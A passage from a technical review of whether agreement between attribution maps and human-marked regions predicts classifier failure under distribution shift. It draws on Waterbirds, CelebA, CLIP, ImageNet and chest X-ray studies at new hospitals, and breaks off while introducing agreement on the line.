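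Some of those answers may be better grounded than they look. If a question is about the colour of a football player's shirt and the annotation marks only one player, the "irrelevant" objects include teammates in the same shirt. The answer then stays the same without the marked player, and FPVG counts it as ungrounded. Yes/no questions cause a similar problem, because a model may repeat its original answer by luck after the relevant object is removed. In the infusion study, only 26% of the OOD questions came with complete information, so many correct answers had to rely on partial evidence or guesswork.

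The objection still weakens the negative result from VisFIS. If most correct answers on an OOD test do not require grounding, even a perfect measure of grounding will correlate poorly with accuracy on that test. VisFIS used the same general method of changing priors, so its tests may partly explain its low correlations.

Reich and Schultz's remedy is a new test, GQA-AUG, which they built so that good performance requires grounding. They also show that training on infused inputs can improve performance on it. A close link between grounding and accuracy on such a test is partly built in, and simple arithmetic shows how. Let g be the share of answers that are well grounded, and let A₁ and A₀ be the accuracy of grounded and ungrounded answers. Then

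accuracy = g × A₁ + (1 − g) × A₀

If accuracy on grounded answers (A₁) and on ungrounded answers (A₀) stays fixed, raising the share of grounded answers (g) by ten percentage points raises overall accuracy by a tenth of the difference between A₁ and A₀. With UpDn's OOD figures of 44% and 30%, that is 1.4 points, which differences in reasoning ability or in the detector could easily hide. On a test where ungrounded answers fail 95% of the time, A₀ is 5%, and with A₁ still at 44% the same improvement in grounding raises accuracy by 3.9 points.

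Such a test is a good way to find out whether a model is grounded. It cannot show how well grounding predicts accuracy elsewhere, because the test's designers chose A₀. At a new site, A₀ depends on which shortcuts still work, which a developer usually does not know before release.

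## Image benchmarks with spurious features

Some photograph collections have labels for the spurious feature as well as the class. Researchers can use these labels to compare a model's agreement score with its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy on any combination of class and spurious feature. The two most popular collections are Waterbirds, which has birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, which has celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "blond hair" and "male".

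### Attention-IoU on Waterbirds

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, designed an agreement score that needs no cut-off for "high" attribution. They scale the Grad-CAM map A and the mask M so that each adds up to 1, then calculate

score = Σ AᵢMᵢ / Σ ((Aᵢ + Mᵢ)/2)²

over all grid cells i. Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. An evenly spread map scores well above 0, though. If the mask covers a fraction p of the picture, even attribution scores 4p/(1 + 3p), which is 0.5 for a mask over a fifth of the picture and 0.8 for a mask over half of it.

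Serianni and colleagues trained small networks on versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the birds had their usual background, with 20 networks per version, and tested them all on balanced backgrounds. From the least to the most biased version, average worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%, and the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.42. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 74% and the score by only 42%, although the paper describes the two falls as almost exactly proportional. If birds fill about 15% of the picture, attribution spread evenly across it would score 0.42, so the score may have had little room to fall further.

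This is a clear success for an agreement score, and ID accuracy would probably have missed the problem, since a stronger background correlation makes the training distribution easier. However, a developer normally has to choose between models trained on one dataset, and averages for each version do not show whether the score helps with that choice. Among networks trained on the most biased version, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points. Chang and colleagues used one version of Waterbirds and found that agreement was only weakly related to accuracy on opposite backgrounds.

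### Faces and hidden confounders

Serianni and colleagues compared 17 CelebA attributes, using masks of the matching part of the face. They defined groups by the attribute and the "male" label, and found no strong relationship between the score and worst-group accuracy. Glasses had a high score and high worst-group accuracy. Lipstick had fairly high worst-group accuracy but a low score, because its attribution also covered the eyes, nose and hair.

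This result is hard to interpret because each attribute is a separate task with a mask of a different size, and small masks tend to get lower scores. The team also excluded any group that made up less than 1% of the test set. Predictions of "lipstick" and "male" had an absolute correlation of 0.88, so men labelled as wearing lipstick, for whom a gender shortcut would give the wrong answer, were probably rare enough to be left out.

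The same formula can compare two attribution maps, such as those for "blond hair" and "male". Blond hair and wavy hair had similar correlations with "male" (0.34 and 0.37), but blond hair's map overlapped more with the "male" map (0.72 against 0.65). When the researchers resampled the training data to weaken the correlation with gender, the overlap fell for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair. They suspect a hidden confounder, an unlabelled feature related to both blond hair and gender, and warn that rebalancing the data might not help.

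The team could not have suspected this from label statistics alone. But two maps can also overlap because two different features are in the same place. The team found this with glasses, which had an overlap of 0.86 with "male" despite a correlation of only 0.26. When they trained the "male" classifier only on faces with glasses, its attribution moved to the mouth, so it had probably been using the eyes and not the glasses. Something similar could explain the constant overlap for blond hair.

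### Fine-tuned CLIP models

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, measured both agreement and worst-group accuracy for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They used two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a vision transformer (ViT). Their agreement score is

AIoU = IoU_true / (IoU_true + IoU_rival)

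where IoU_true is the overlap between the object's bounding box and the Grad-CAM map for the correct class, and IoU_rival is the largest overlap for any other class. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, AIoU is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means that the correct class's map fits the box no better than a wrong class's map.

The table gives results on Waterbirds. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so it serves as ID accuracy. Group DRO trains a model to minimise the loss on the worst group. The last two rows show versions of the paper's own method, which separates birds from backgrounds using either text or image labels.

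| Training | ResNet, average | ResNet, worst group | ResNet, AIoU | ViT, average | ViT, worst group | ViT, AIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 90.8% | 44.9% | 0.507 | 88.5% | 34.0% | 0.579 |
| CLIP's own loss | 81.3% | 77.1% | 0.510 | 97.2% | 89.7% | 0.687 |
| Ordinary classification | 93.5% | 54.4% | 0.514 | 96.8% | 58.1% | 0.636 |
| Group DRO | 83.3% | 73.7% | 0.509 | 94.1% | 90.8% | 0.669 |
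| New method, text | 84.7% | 77.5% | 0.628 | 97.1% | 89.7% | 0.698 |
| New method, images | 83.2% | 77.5% | 0.654 | 96.9% | 90.5% | 0.716 |

AIoU and worst-group accuracy rank the models only roughly alike, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the ResNet and 0.64 for the ViT. Average accuracy tracks worst-group accuracy less well, with correlations of −0.61 and 0.23. Agreement therefore seems to add information here that average accuracy lacks, as expected when a planted shortcut makes ID accuracy misleading. But with six models per encoder, neither correlation for AIoU is reliably above zero.

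Much of the ResNet correlation also comes from the new method's result. Across the other four ResNet models, AIoU ranges only from 0.507 to 0.514, while worst-group accuracy ranges from 44.9% to 77.1%. Comparing models across encoders is even riskier, because the pretrained ViT has a higher AIoU than the ResNet fine-tuned with CLIP's own loss but less than half its worst-group accuracy.

Measuring agreement only on the worst group weakens the correlations to 0.46 and 0.32. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss lowered the pretrained ResNet's AIoU on that group from 0.479 to 0.128 while raising accuracy by 32 points.

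A second task was to tell baby pacifiers from water bottles, with a baby's face as the shortcut. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss raised worst-group accuracy from 30.8% to 91.7%, while average AIoU went from 0.651 to 0.650. Ordinary classification training and the new method tied at 96.2%, although the new method had the higher AIoU (0.720 against 0.661). The test set had only 50 images per class, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

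### Retraining only the last layer

A network can have poor worst-group accuracy even if it has learned the right features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on images of birds on a plain grey background.

| Training birds on their usual background | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, grey background |
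|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognise birds almost equally well once the background is removed. Ying and colleagues used accuracy with only the relevant region visible as an RRR metric for visual question answering. This metric would hardly distinguish these networks, although their worst-group accuracies differ by up to 53 points.

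The remedy, called deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA's blond-hair task. Average accuracy fell by about four percentage points on each. The CelebA gain is evidence against the suggestion that a hidden confounder would make rebalancing ineffective for blond hair.

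DFR changes only the last layer, so a score computed only from activations below that layer is the same before and after DFR. Such a score can show that a network has learned to recognise birds, but not how much its predictions depend on that ability.

Grad-CAM maps do change, because they also depend on the last layer. In a ResNet, the class score is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps. The Grad-CAM map is proportional to Σₖ wₖAₖ, where Aₖ is a feature map and wₖ is its weight in the last layer, with negative values then set to zero. Suppose one feature map is active only on the bird and another only on the background, with equal total activation. If their weights are 1 and 2, a third of the attribution falls on the bird. If retraining changes the weights to 1 and 0.1, the bird's share rises to 91%.

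The maps do not always improve this clearly. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to a skin-cancer dataset in which nearly half the benign training images show a coloured patch and no malignant ones do. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, initially the worst group, rose from 64% to 86%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94% to 78%, making them the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points, not 21.

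After retraining, activation maps for some benign images still highlighted the patch. Le and colleagues traced this to neurons that respond to the patch when there is one and to the lesion otherwise. Retraining can only raise or lower the weight of such a neuron as a whole. The maps are a few selected examples, and a patch may attract attribution simply because it stands out. However, accuracy also suggests that the patch still matters. It was 99% on malignant lesions with a patch and 86% on those without, and 96% and 78% on benign lesions. The researchers had pasted the patches onto the malignant images, so the classifier may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

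If neurons specialise, attribution could help choose which to keep. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) scored each neuron in a pretrained network by its average attribution on the bird's pixels minus its average on the background's. They then trained a linear classifier on only the highest-scoring neurons. For a ResNet-50, keeping 100 of 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.2% to 67.7%. The method also helped with RegNetY, another convolutional network, but made results worse with DINOv2, a vision transformer whose neurons differed less in their scores.

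The study ranks neurons within a network, so it does not show whether the score can rank networks. It does suggest that foreground attribution contains some information about which neurons will work when backgrounds change. Group labels were more useful. A linear transformation trained with them to separate bird features from background features reached 78.7% with the ResNet. Selecting 20 of the resulting features by attribution raised this to 81.0%, while keeping 20 principal components, which requires no masks, gave 81.7%.

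Building localised explanations into a classifier does not guarantee robustness. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) presents a model that bases its answers on concepts found in parts of the image. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.0%, better than similar concept-based models but far below DFR's 92.9%.

### Human importance maps for ImageNet

Models trained on ImageNet learn shortcuts that occur in ordinary photographs, unlike the one deliberately built into Waterbirds. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared the input gradients of 84 ImageNet models with human importance maps. The maps came from ClickMe, a game in which people reveal the parts of a picture that they think identify the object. The agreement score was the rank correlation between a model's gradients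 and the human map, divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the human participants.

DenseNet121 had the highest agreement with the human maps, at 38% of the human level (a raw correlation of about 0.25). Among models more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest ImageNet accuracy, 85.8%, but its agreement was 22%, the same as BagNet33's, which had 63% accuracy. The same pattern appeared with a second set of human maps and in a test that compared how people and models classified pictures with only some of the important pixels visible.

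If accuracy under shift rises with ordinary accuracy, these results count against using agreement to choose between ImageNet models. But Fel and colleagues did not measure accuracy under shift, and they acknowledge that the most accurate models may owe part of their advantage to shortcuts in ImageNet. In that case, low agreement could still be a useful warning. The measure itself is also questionable, because only half the models beat a control that used the average human map for every picture, and that map mostly reflects people's tendency to mark the centre.

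Accuracy and agreement can rise together. When the team trained a vision transformer to match the human maps, its agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%.

Kirichenko and colleagues reported accuracy under shift alongside shape bias, a behavioural measure of whether a model uses the right features. Shape bias is how often a model follows shape, as people mostly do, when an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4% and an accuracy of 39.8% on ImageNet-C, which contains corrupted photographs. A version trained on images without normal textures had a shape bias of 81.4% but an accuracy of only 38.1%. A third version, trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, had the lowest shape bias, 20.5%, and the highest accuracy, 42.3%.

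### Background noise and adversarial training

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested reliance on backgrounds without using attribution. They added random noise to either the object or the background in about 5,000 test images and measured accuracy. Their relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

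where a_bg and a_fg are accuracy with noise on the background and on the object, and ā is their mean. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the mean is 70%, the largest possible gap is 60 points and RFS is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. Higher values mean that the model depends more on the object.

All the models had at least 90% accuracy on clean images, so their in-distribution accuracy differed little. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) varied widely and was lowest for adversarially trained ResNets. These networks and a group trained without labels also lost the most accuracy when the backgrounds were replaced with grey. Yet the IoU between Grad-CAM maps and object masks was similar across models. An agreement score based on this overlap would not have revealed the large differences in how the models responded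 to changed backgrounds.

Input gradients may be even more misleading here. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) updates the ClickMe comparison using smoothed gradients. The model with the highest agreement was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind of network with the lowest RFS, though the two studies may not have used the same network. A developer who chose a model by its agreement with the human maps could end up with one that depends unusually heavily on backgrounds.

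*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) offers a theoretical explanation based on linear models. An attacker who can move the input a distance of at most ε can change the output of a linear model with weights w by at most ε‖w‖, so adversarial training favours small weights. Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal the label y in training. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) then give the same predictions, but their lengths are 1 and 0.71, so adversarial training favours the model that uses both features. If the spurious feature becomes −y at a new site, that model's output is always 0.

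The effect depends on how the attack measures distance. If it limits the largest change to any one feature (an ℓ∞ attack), the size of w is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both models, so neither has an advantage. But if the spurious feature equals 2y, a weight of 0.5 on that feature alone is enough to output y, and adversarial training favors the shortcut. This matches the paper's finding that ℓ∞ training increases spurious reliance only when the spurious features have the larger scale.

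Robustness to attack also does not make models classify as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the images, matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The four classifiers used to make the images each matched people's choices about half the time. This is weaker evidence, because exactly one classifier in each pair could match any given choice, so their average had to be 50%. It shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

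### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

The highest correlation an agreement score can reach also depends on the quality of the outcome measure it has to predict. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for many training methods across benchmarks. Accuracies on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA, and negatively with those on NICO++, another photograph benchmark. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

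This limits how well a single score for each training method can predict results across benchmarks. If results on two benchmarks have a correlation of r across methods, a score that predicts both equally well can have a correlation of at most √((1 + r)/2) with either. This maximum is 0.71 for r = 0 and 0.59 for r = −0.3. Developers can avoid this limit by computing agreement separately for each dataset, but they can't assume that a method with high agreement on Waterbirds will be robust elsewhere.

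Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks that pose a similar problem should rank methods similarly. To measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature, they calculate

K = log [P(worst group | reweighted model) / P(worst group | ordinary model)]

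where each P is the probability a model assigns to the correct labels of the worst group's test images. The reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training. A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot.

K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. Shortcuts are apparently not the main difficulty in NICO++, so even a perfect measure of reliance on them might not predict worst-group accuracy there. ImageNet-9 with its original backgrounds fails all three requirements. An ordinary model's accuracy varies little between its groups (the standard deviation is 0.65 points), which may be why Chang and colleagues found no positive relationship between agreement and accuracy on those images.

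Waterbirds and CelebA meet the requirements reasonably well. Waterbirds' good result probably comes partly from Citybirds, a near-copy with urban and rural backgrounds that the researchers built as a check. Citybirds has the same K as Waterbirds, so agreement between them is unsurprising.

Even on a valid benchmark, results from different studies are hard to combine. Worst-group accuracy for Group DRO on Waterbirds is 91.4% in the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, 86.0% in the one for the concept-based model and 84.8% in the one by Bell and colleagues. This 6.6-point range is larger than the 5.3-point standard deviation Bell and colleagues found between training methods on Waterbirds. A fair test of an agreement score therefore has to compare models trained and evaluated under the same conditions.

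## Medical imaging systems tested at new hospitals

The best-known successes in using attribution to predict failure come from medicine, where researchers have tested X-ray classifiers at hospitals that supplied none of the training data. In two of these cases, attribution highlighted markers near the edge of the image, and the classifiers performed worse at the new hospitals.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

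In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from a network of hospitals in Indiana.

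The shortcut was to recognize which hospital an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH images, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUROC of 0.861 without using the X-rays. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of images from each of the two. Its attribution was strongest in the corners of the images, and on individual images it highlighted the metal token that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side.

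Those maps explain a network trained to identify the hospital, so they show how easily a network could recognise the hospital, but not that pneumonia networks exploit this. To show that, Zech and colleagues drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied between sets.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
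|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks' ranking at familiar hospitals is exactly reversed in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the order in the last column is uncertain, but the gap between the two columns was statistically significant in every row except the first. Because ID accuracy is misleading here, an agreement score has its best chance of adding useful information.

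A score based on how much attribution falls inside a lung mask might still have missed the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into a 7 × 7 grid, their network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 of the 49 regions, on average. A region's features also draw on its surroundings, so this doesn't prove that the lungs alone are enough to identify the hospital. But differences in scanner or image compression would affect lung pixels too, and if a network used those differences in the lungs, its attribution would fall inside the mask.

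Testing the joint network on each hospital separately would have been a much simpler and sufficient check. The network's AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, no better than its 0.815 in Indiana. Most of the apparent drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore came from pooling two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates.

### COVID-19 detectors

The second case is stronger because the maps explain the disease classifier itself. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the design of several published COVID-19 detectors. In their first dataset, all the positive X-rays came from a collection built from journal figures and websites, and all the negatives came from NIH, so any systematic difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In their second dataset, the positives and negatives came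 from the same region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. AUROC was about 0.99 on new images from the training sources and 0.70 or 0.76 on the other dataset. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks also did worse on the other dataset. Performance still dropped when the test included only positives in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a change in the meaning of the label is an unlikely explanation.

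The attribution method was expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted left/right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. In one positive X-ray, the bottom corners were highlighted most strongly, and in another only the diaphragm stood out.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions by training generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. The networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease would, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class.

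The other test was to edit X-rays by hand. Putting a marker from a positive image onto a negative one raised the log odds of COVID-19 from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in predicted probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. The reverse swap lowered the log odds from 10.00 to 4.37, so that image still counted as positive. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log odds by about 6.5.

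Attribution worked here as its supporters hope. The maps suggested that the classifier relied on specific features a radiologist would not use, experiments confirmed this, and the classifier performed poorly elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. They added that an external test can miss shortcuts that exist at both sites. For example, patient positioning differed between positives and negatives in both of their datasets, so it may have raised even the external AUROC.

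The edits were still essential because a white letter on a dark corner is the kind of feature that attracted attribution in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, whether or not the network used it. The original map also did not indicate that shoulder position mattered, since the maps highlighted the negative patient's shoulders only after the researchers had moved them.

In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), Harkness, Hall and colleagues report a similar but less conclusive case. They retrained three published COVID-19 detectors on COVIDx, a popular public dataset. A clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps found that the maps commonly highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the hazy lung areas typical of the disease. Accuracy was 86% to 88% on COVIDx but 22% to 45% on X-rays from a hospital trust in Leeds. Always answering "COVID-19" would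 have scored 45% on the Leeds X-rays.

Shortcuts probably explain only part of that fall. COVIDx took 4,305 "pneumonia" images from one source, but only 264 of them originally had that label, and its "normal" class left out patients with other lung problems. Classifying the Leeds data was therefore a different and harder task, and a classifier with perfect maps might have failed at it too.

### How often would the warning be false?

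The Zech and DeGrave cases begin with classifiers that failed, so they provide evidence about the maps of failing classifiers but not about how often classifiers that work well at new hospitals have equally poor maps. A developer needs that rate to judge how reliable a warning is. Suppose 20 of 100 classifiers would fail at a new hospital and 18 of those 20 have poor maps. If half of the 80 sound classifiers also have poor maps, the developer gets 58 warnings, of which 40 are false. If only a tenth of them do, the developer gets 26 warnings, of which 8 are false.

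Attribution maps are often poor even without a change of hospital. In CheXlocalize, a collection of X-rays from Stanford Hospital, two radiologists outlined ten findings, and three others marked the same findings to provide a human benchmark. Seven attribution methods, tested on classifiers trained on Stanford data, all located the findings less well than the benchmark radiologists did. The best combination was Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, the type of network that both Zech and DeGrave used. On average, its IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower.

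A model could classify a finding accurately even when its attribution map located the finding poorly. For support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, AUROC was 0.969 but IoU was 0.16. The maps fell furthest below radiologists on lung lesions, where their IoU was 76% lower. Across all findings, IoU was lower for small, elongated or irregular shapes.

Much of this follows from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, a map centred on the finding might spill over by one cell on every side. If an enlarged heart fills 5 × 5 cells, the map fills 7 × 7 and IoU is 25/49, or 0.51. If a lesion fills one cell, the map fills nine and IoU is 0.11. Both classifiers may be using the right feature, so a low score can come from the shape of the finding or the method's resolution. The CheXlocalize paper says it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether the model or the method is at fault.

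They also found that IoU rose with the model's confidence for all ten findings, with an overall rank correlation of 0.29. Part of this link comes from the scoring method, because they blanked the map whenever the predicted probability fell below a chosen level, so those predictions scored an IoU of zero. Hit rates, which did not involve blanking, rose with confidence for only four of the ten findings. To the extent that the link is real, an agreement score partly repeats information that a developer already has from the model's confidence.

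### Maps and performance in Stanford and Hanoi

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH data and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The table compares the models' AUROC with their localisation, measured as the share of findings for which the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline or box. The NIH AUROC varies between comparisons because each comparison includes only findings that both sites label.

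| Network and new site | AUROC, NIH → new site | Hit rate, NIH → new site |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.857 → 0.824 | 0.487 → 0.541 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.829 → 0.893 | 0.487 → 0.327 |
| Vision transformer, Stanford | 0.844 → 0.803 | 0.188 → 0.368 |
| Vision transformer, Hanoi | 0.817 → 0.886 | 0.188 → 0.224 |

In three of the four transfers, localisation and AUROC moved in opposite directions. Someone monitoring DenseNet-121 by its maps would have been concerned about its performance in Hanoi, where its AUROC was higher than at its original site, and reassured at Stanford, where its AUROC was slightly lower.

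These hit rates are hard to compare because the sites had different mixes of findings. At NIH, DenseNet-121's map peaked in the right place for 96% of enlarged hearts. In Hanoi, it did so for 5% of cases of pleural thickening, a thin target at the edge of the lung. The rise in AUROC in Hanoi may also come from better labels, since five radiologists agreed on each Hanoi label, while NIH extracted its labels from written reports. Both problems would also affect monitoring at a real hospital, though.

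Chapagai and colleagues also tested the claim for single inputs. For every finding that a network flagged, they divided the share of attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. They measured how well this ratio separated correct flags from false ones, where 0.5 is chance. For DenseNet-121, the ratio scored 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence scored between 0.61 and 0.69.

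Adding the ratio to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at NIH never helped much. The confidence intervals exclude a gain of more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, it made DenseNet-121's detector worse, because more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH, after allowing for confidence, but with fewer in Hanoi. The researchers attribute much of this reversal to the different mix of findings.

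However, a chest outline is a very broad mask. A false alarm about the left lung and a correct flag can both have all their attribution inside the chest, so the ratio is unlikely to distinguish them. An outline of the finding itself would be a stricter test, but at a new hospital someone would have to make the diagnosis before drawing it.

Some failures are unrelated to which parts of an image the model relies on. For example, a heat map would not show that the cut-off for a positive result needs adjusting. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs (edema) above others reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.83. But with the cut-off chosen at NIH, it detected only 0.8% of cases at Stanford, compared with 42% at NIH.

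Attribution maps can also look reassuring while a system gets worse. Chapagai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mamun and colleagues in which the share of attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable at an external site while the model's probabilities became less reliable. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes an earlier COVID-19 classifier by Bassi and Attux whose maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, although the experiments still showed dataset bias.

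Two networks and two new sites are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. An estimate would require many classifiers, including ones that did well, with maps scored before release and results from several outside hospitals. Published cases probably over-represent failures, since a detector that reads corner markers usually makes a more memorable paper than a sound detector with untidy maps. Viviano and colleagues' X-ray experiments show that poor maps can accompany much better performance under shift, but the data were artificially skewed.

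### Changing the attribute directly

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can skip the maps. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, vary how much a classifier's internal features reveal about an attribute such as age, then check whether its errors change. The method, called ShorT, works as follows for a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs (effusion):

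1. Add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same features as the diagnosis.
2. Train many versions. In some, the age output pushes the features to carry more information about age, and in others the training signal is reversed so that they carry less.
3. Freeze each version's features and measure how accurately a simple model can predict age from them.
4. Measure how much the true and false positive rates vary with age, and correlate this unfairness with the error in predicting age. A clear negative correlation means that versions with more age information are less fair, which indicates a shortcut.

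Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a model on each of three sets of NIH X-rays. On the original data, the rank correlation was −0.22, a weak but statistically significant sign of a shortcut. When they removed images so that patients with effusion were on average about 11 years older than those without, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they matched the ages, it was 0.12 and not significant. The test therefore gave a stronger signal when they increased the age bias and no significant signal when they removed it. The hospital case reports don't include a check like this.

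Knowing that a network contained information about age was not enough to predict how much its error rate varied with age. Among versions that revealed age about equally well, error rates varied by roughly 47% per decade of life with the biased data and 1.6% with the matched data.

Brown and colleagues also used ShorT to find a shortcut through race in a classifier for enlarged hearts. They did not find one through age in an acne classifier, even though acne patients were much younger than the others and the classifier was clearly less sensitive in older people. They suggest other possible causes for the lower sensitivity, such as acne looking different in older patients. An attribution map could not have distinguished these causes from a shortcut through age, because age has no particular location in a photograph of skin.

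The method needs a suspected attribute, labels for it and the means to retrain the classifier many times. It detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how strong it is. It also measures fairness between patients in the same dataset, so one cannot tell from a positive result how far accuracy will fall at another hospital. To test a hospital-specific cue such as a metal token, it would have to measure performance on images from other hospitals.

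## Other predictors of failure under shift

Drawing masks takes people's time, so an agreement score has to improve on cheaper signals, starting with ID accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

When researchers train many models on one dataset and test them all on another, the models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. On a plot, the two accuracies tend to fall close to a straight line, so researchers call the pattern *accuracy on the line*. They normally apply a probit transformation first, which converts an accuracy into a position on a normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Suppose the line for some pair of datasets is

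probit(OOD accuracy) = 0.8 × probit(ID accuracy) − 0.5

A model with 90% ID accuracy should then have about 70% OOD accuracy, and one with 95% should have about 79%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. Across seven settings, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. At a correlation of 0.95, ID accuracy accounts for 90% of the variation in OOD accuracy, leaving only 10% for any other score to explain. The correlation in the VisFIS experiments was about 0.86, which left roughly a quarter of the variation unexplained.

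However, these collections include models too weak to release, and a wide range of model quality strengthens a correlation. ID accuracy is a poorer guide to the best few candidates, which often have almost the same ID accuracy. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of transformer designs, also suggests that lessons about architecture drawn from ID accuracy may not apply to OOD accuracy.

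### Agreement on the line

In a related method, "agreement" instead means the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. It involves no attributions, human masks or labels. Two bird classifiers that both rely only on the background agree with each other almost perfectly, although their attributions would agree poorly with a mask of the bird.

Baek and colleagues described *agreement on the line* in 2022. They found that when accuracy on the line holds for a set of neural networks, agreement between pairs of those networks follows nearly the same line. A developer can therefore estimate the line without labels from the new site:

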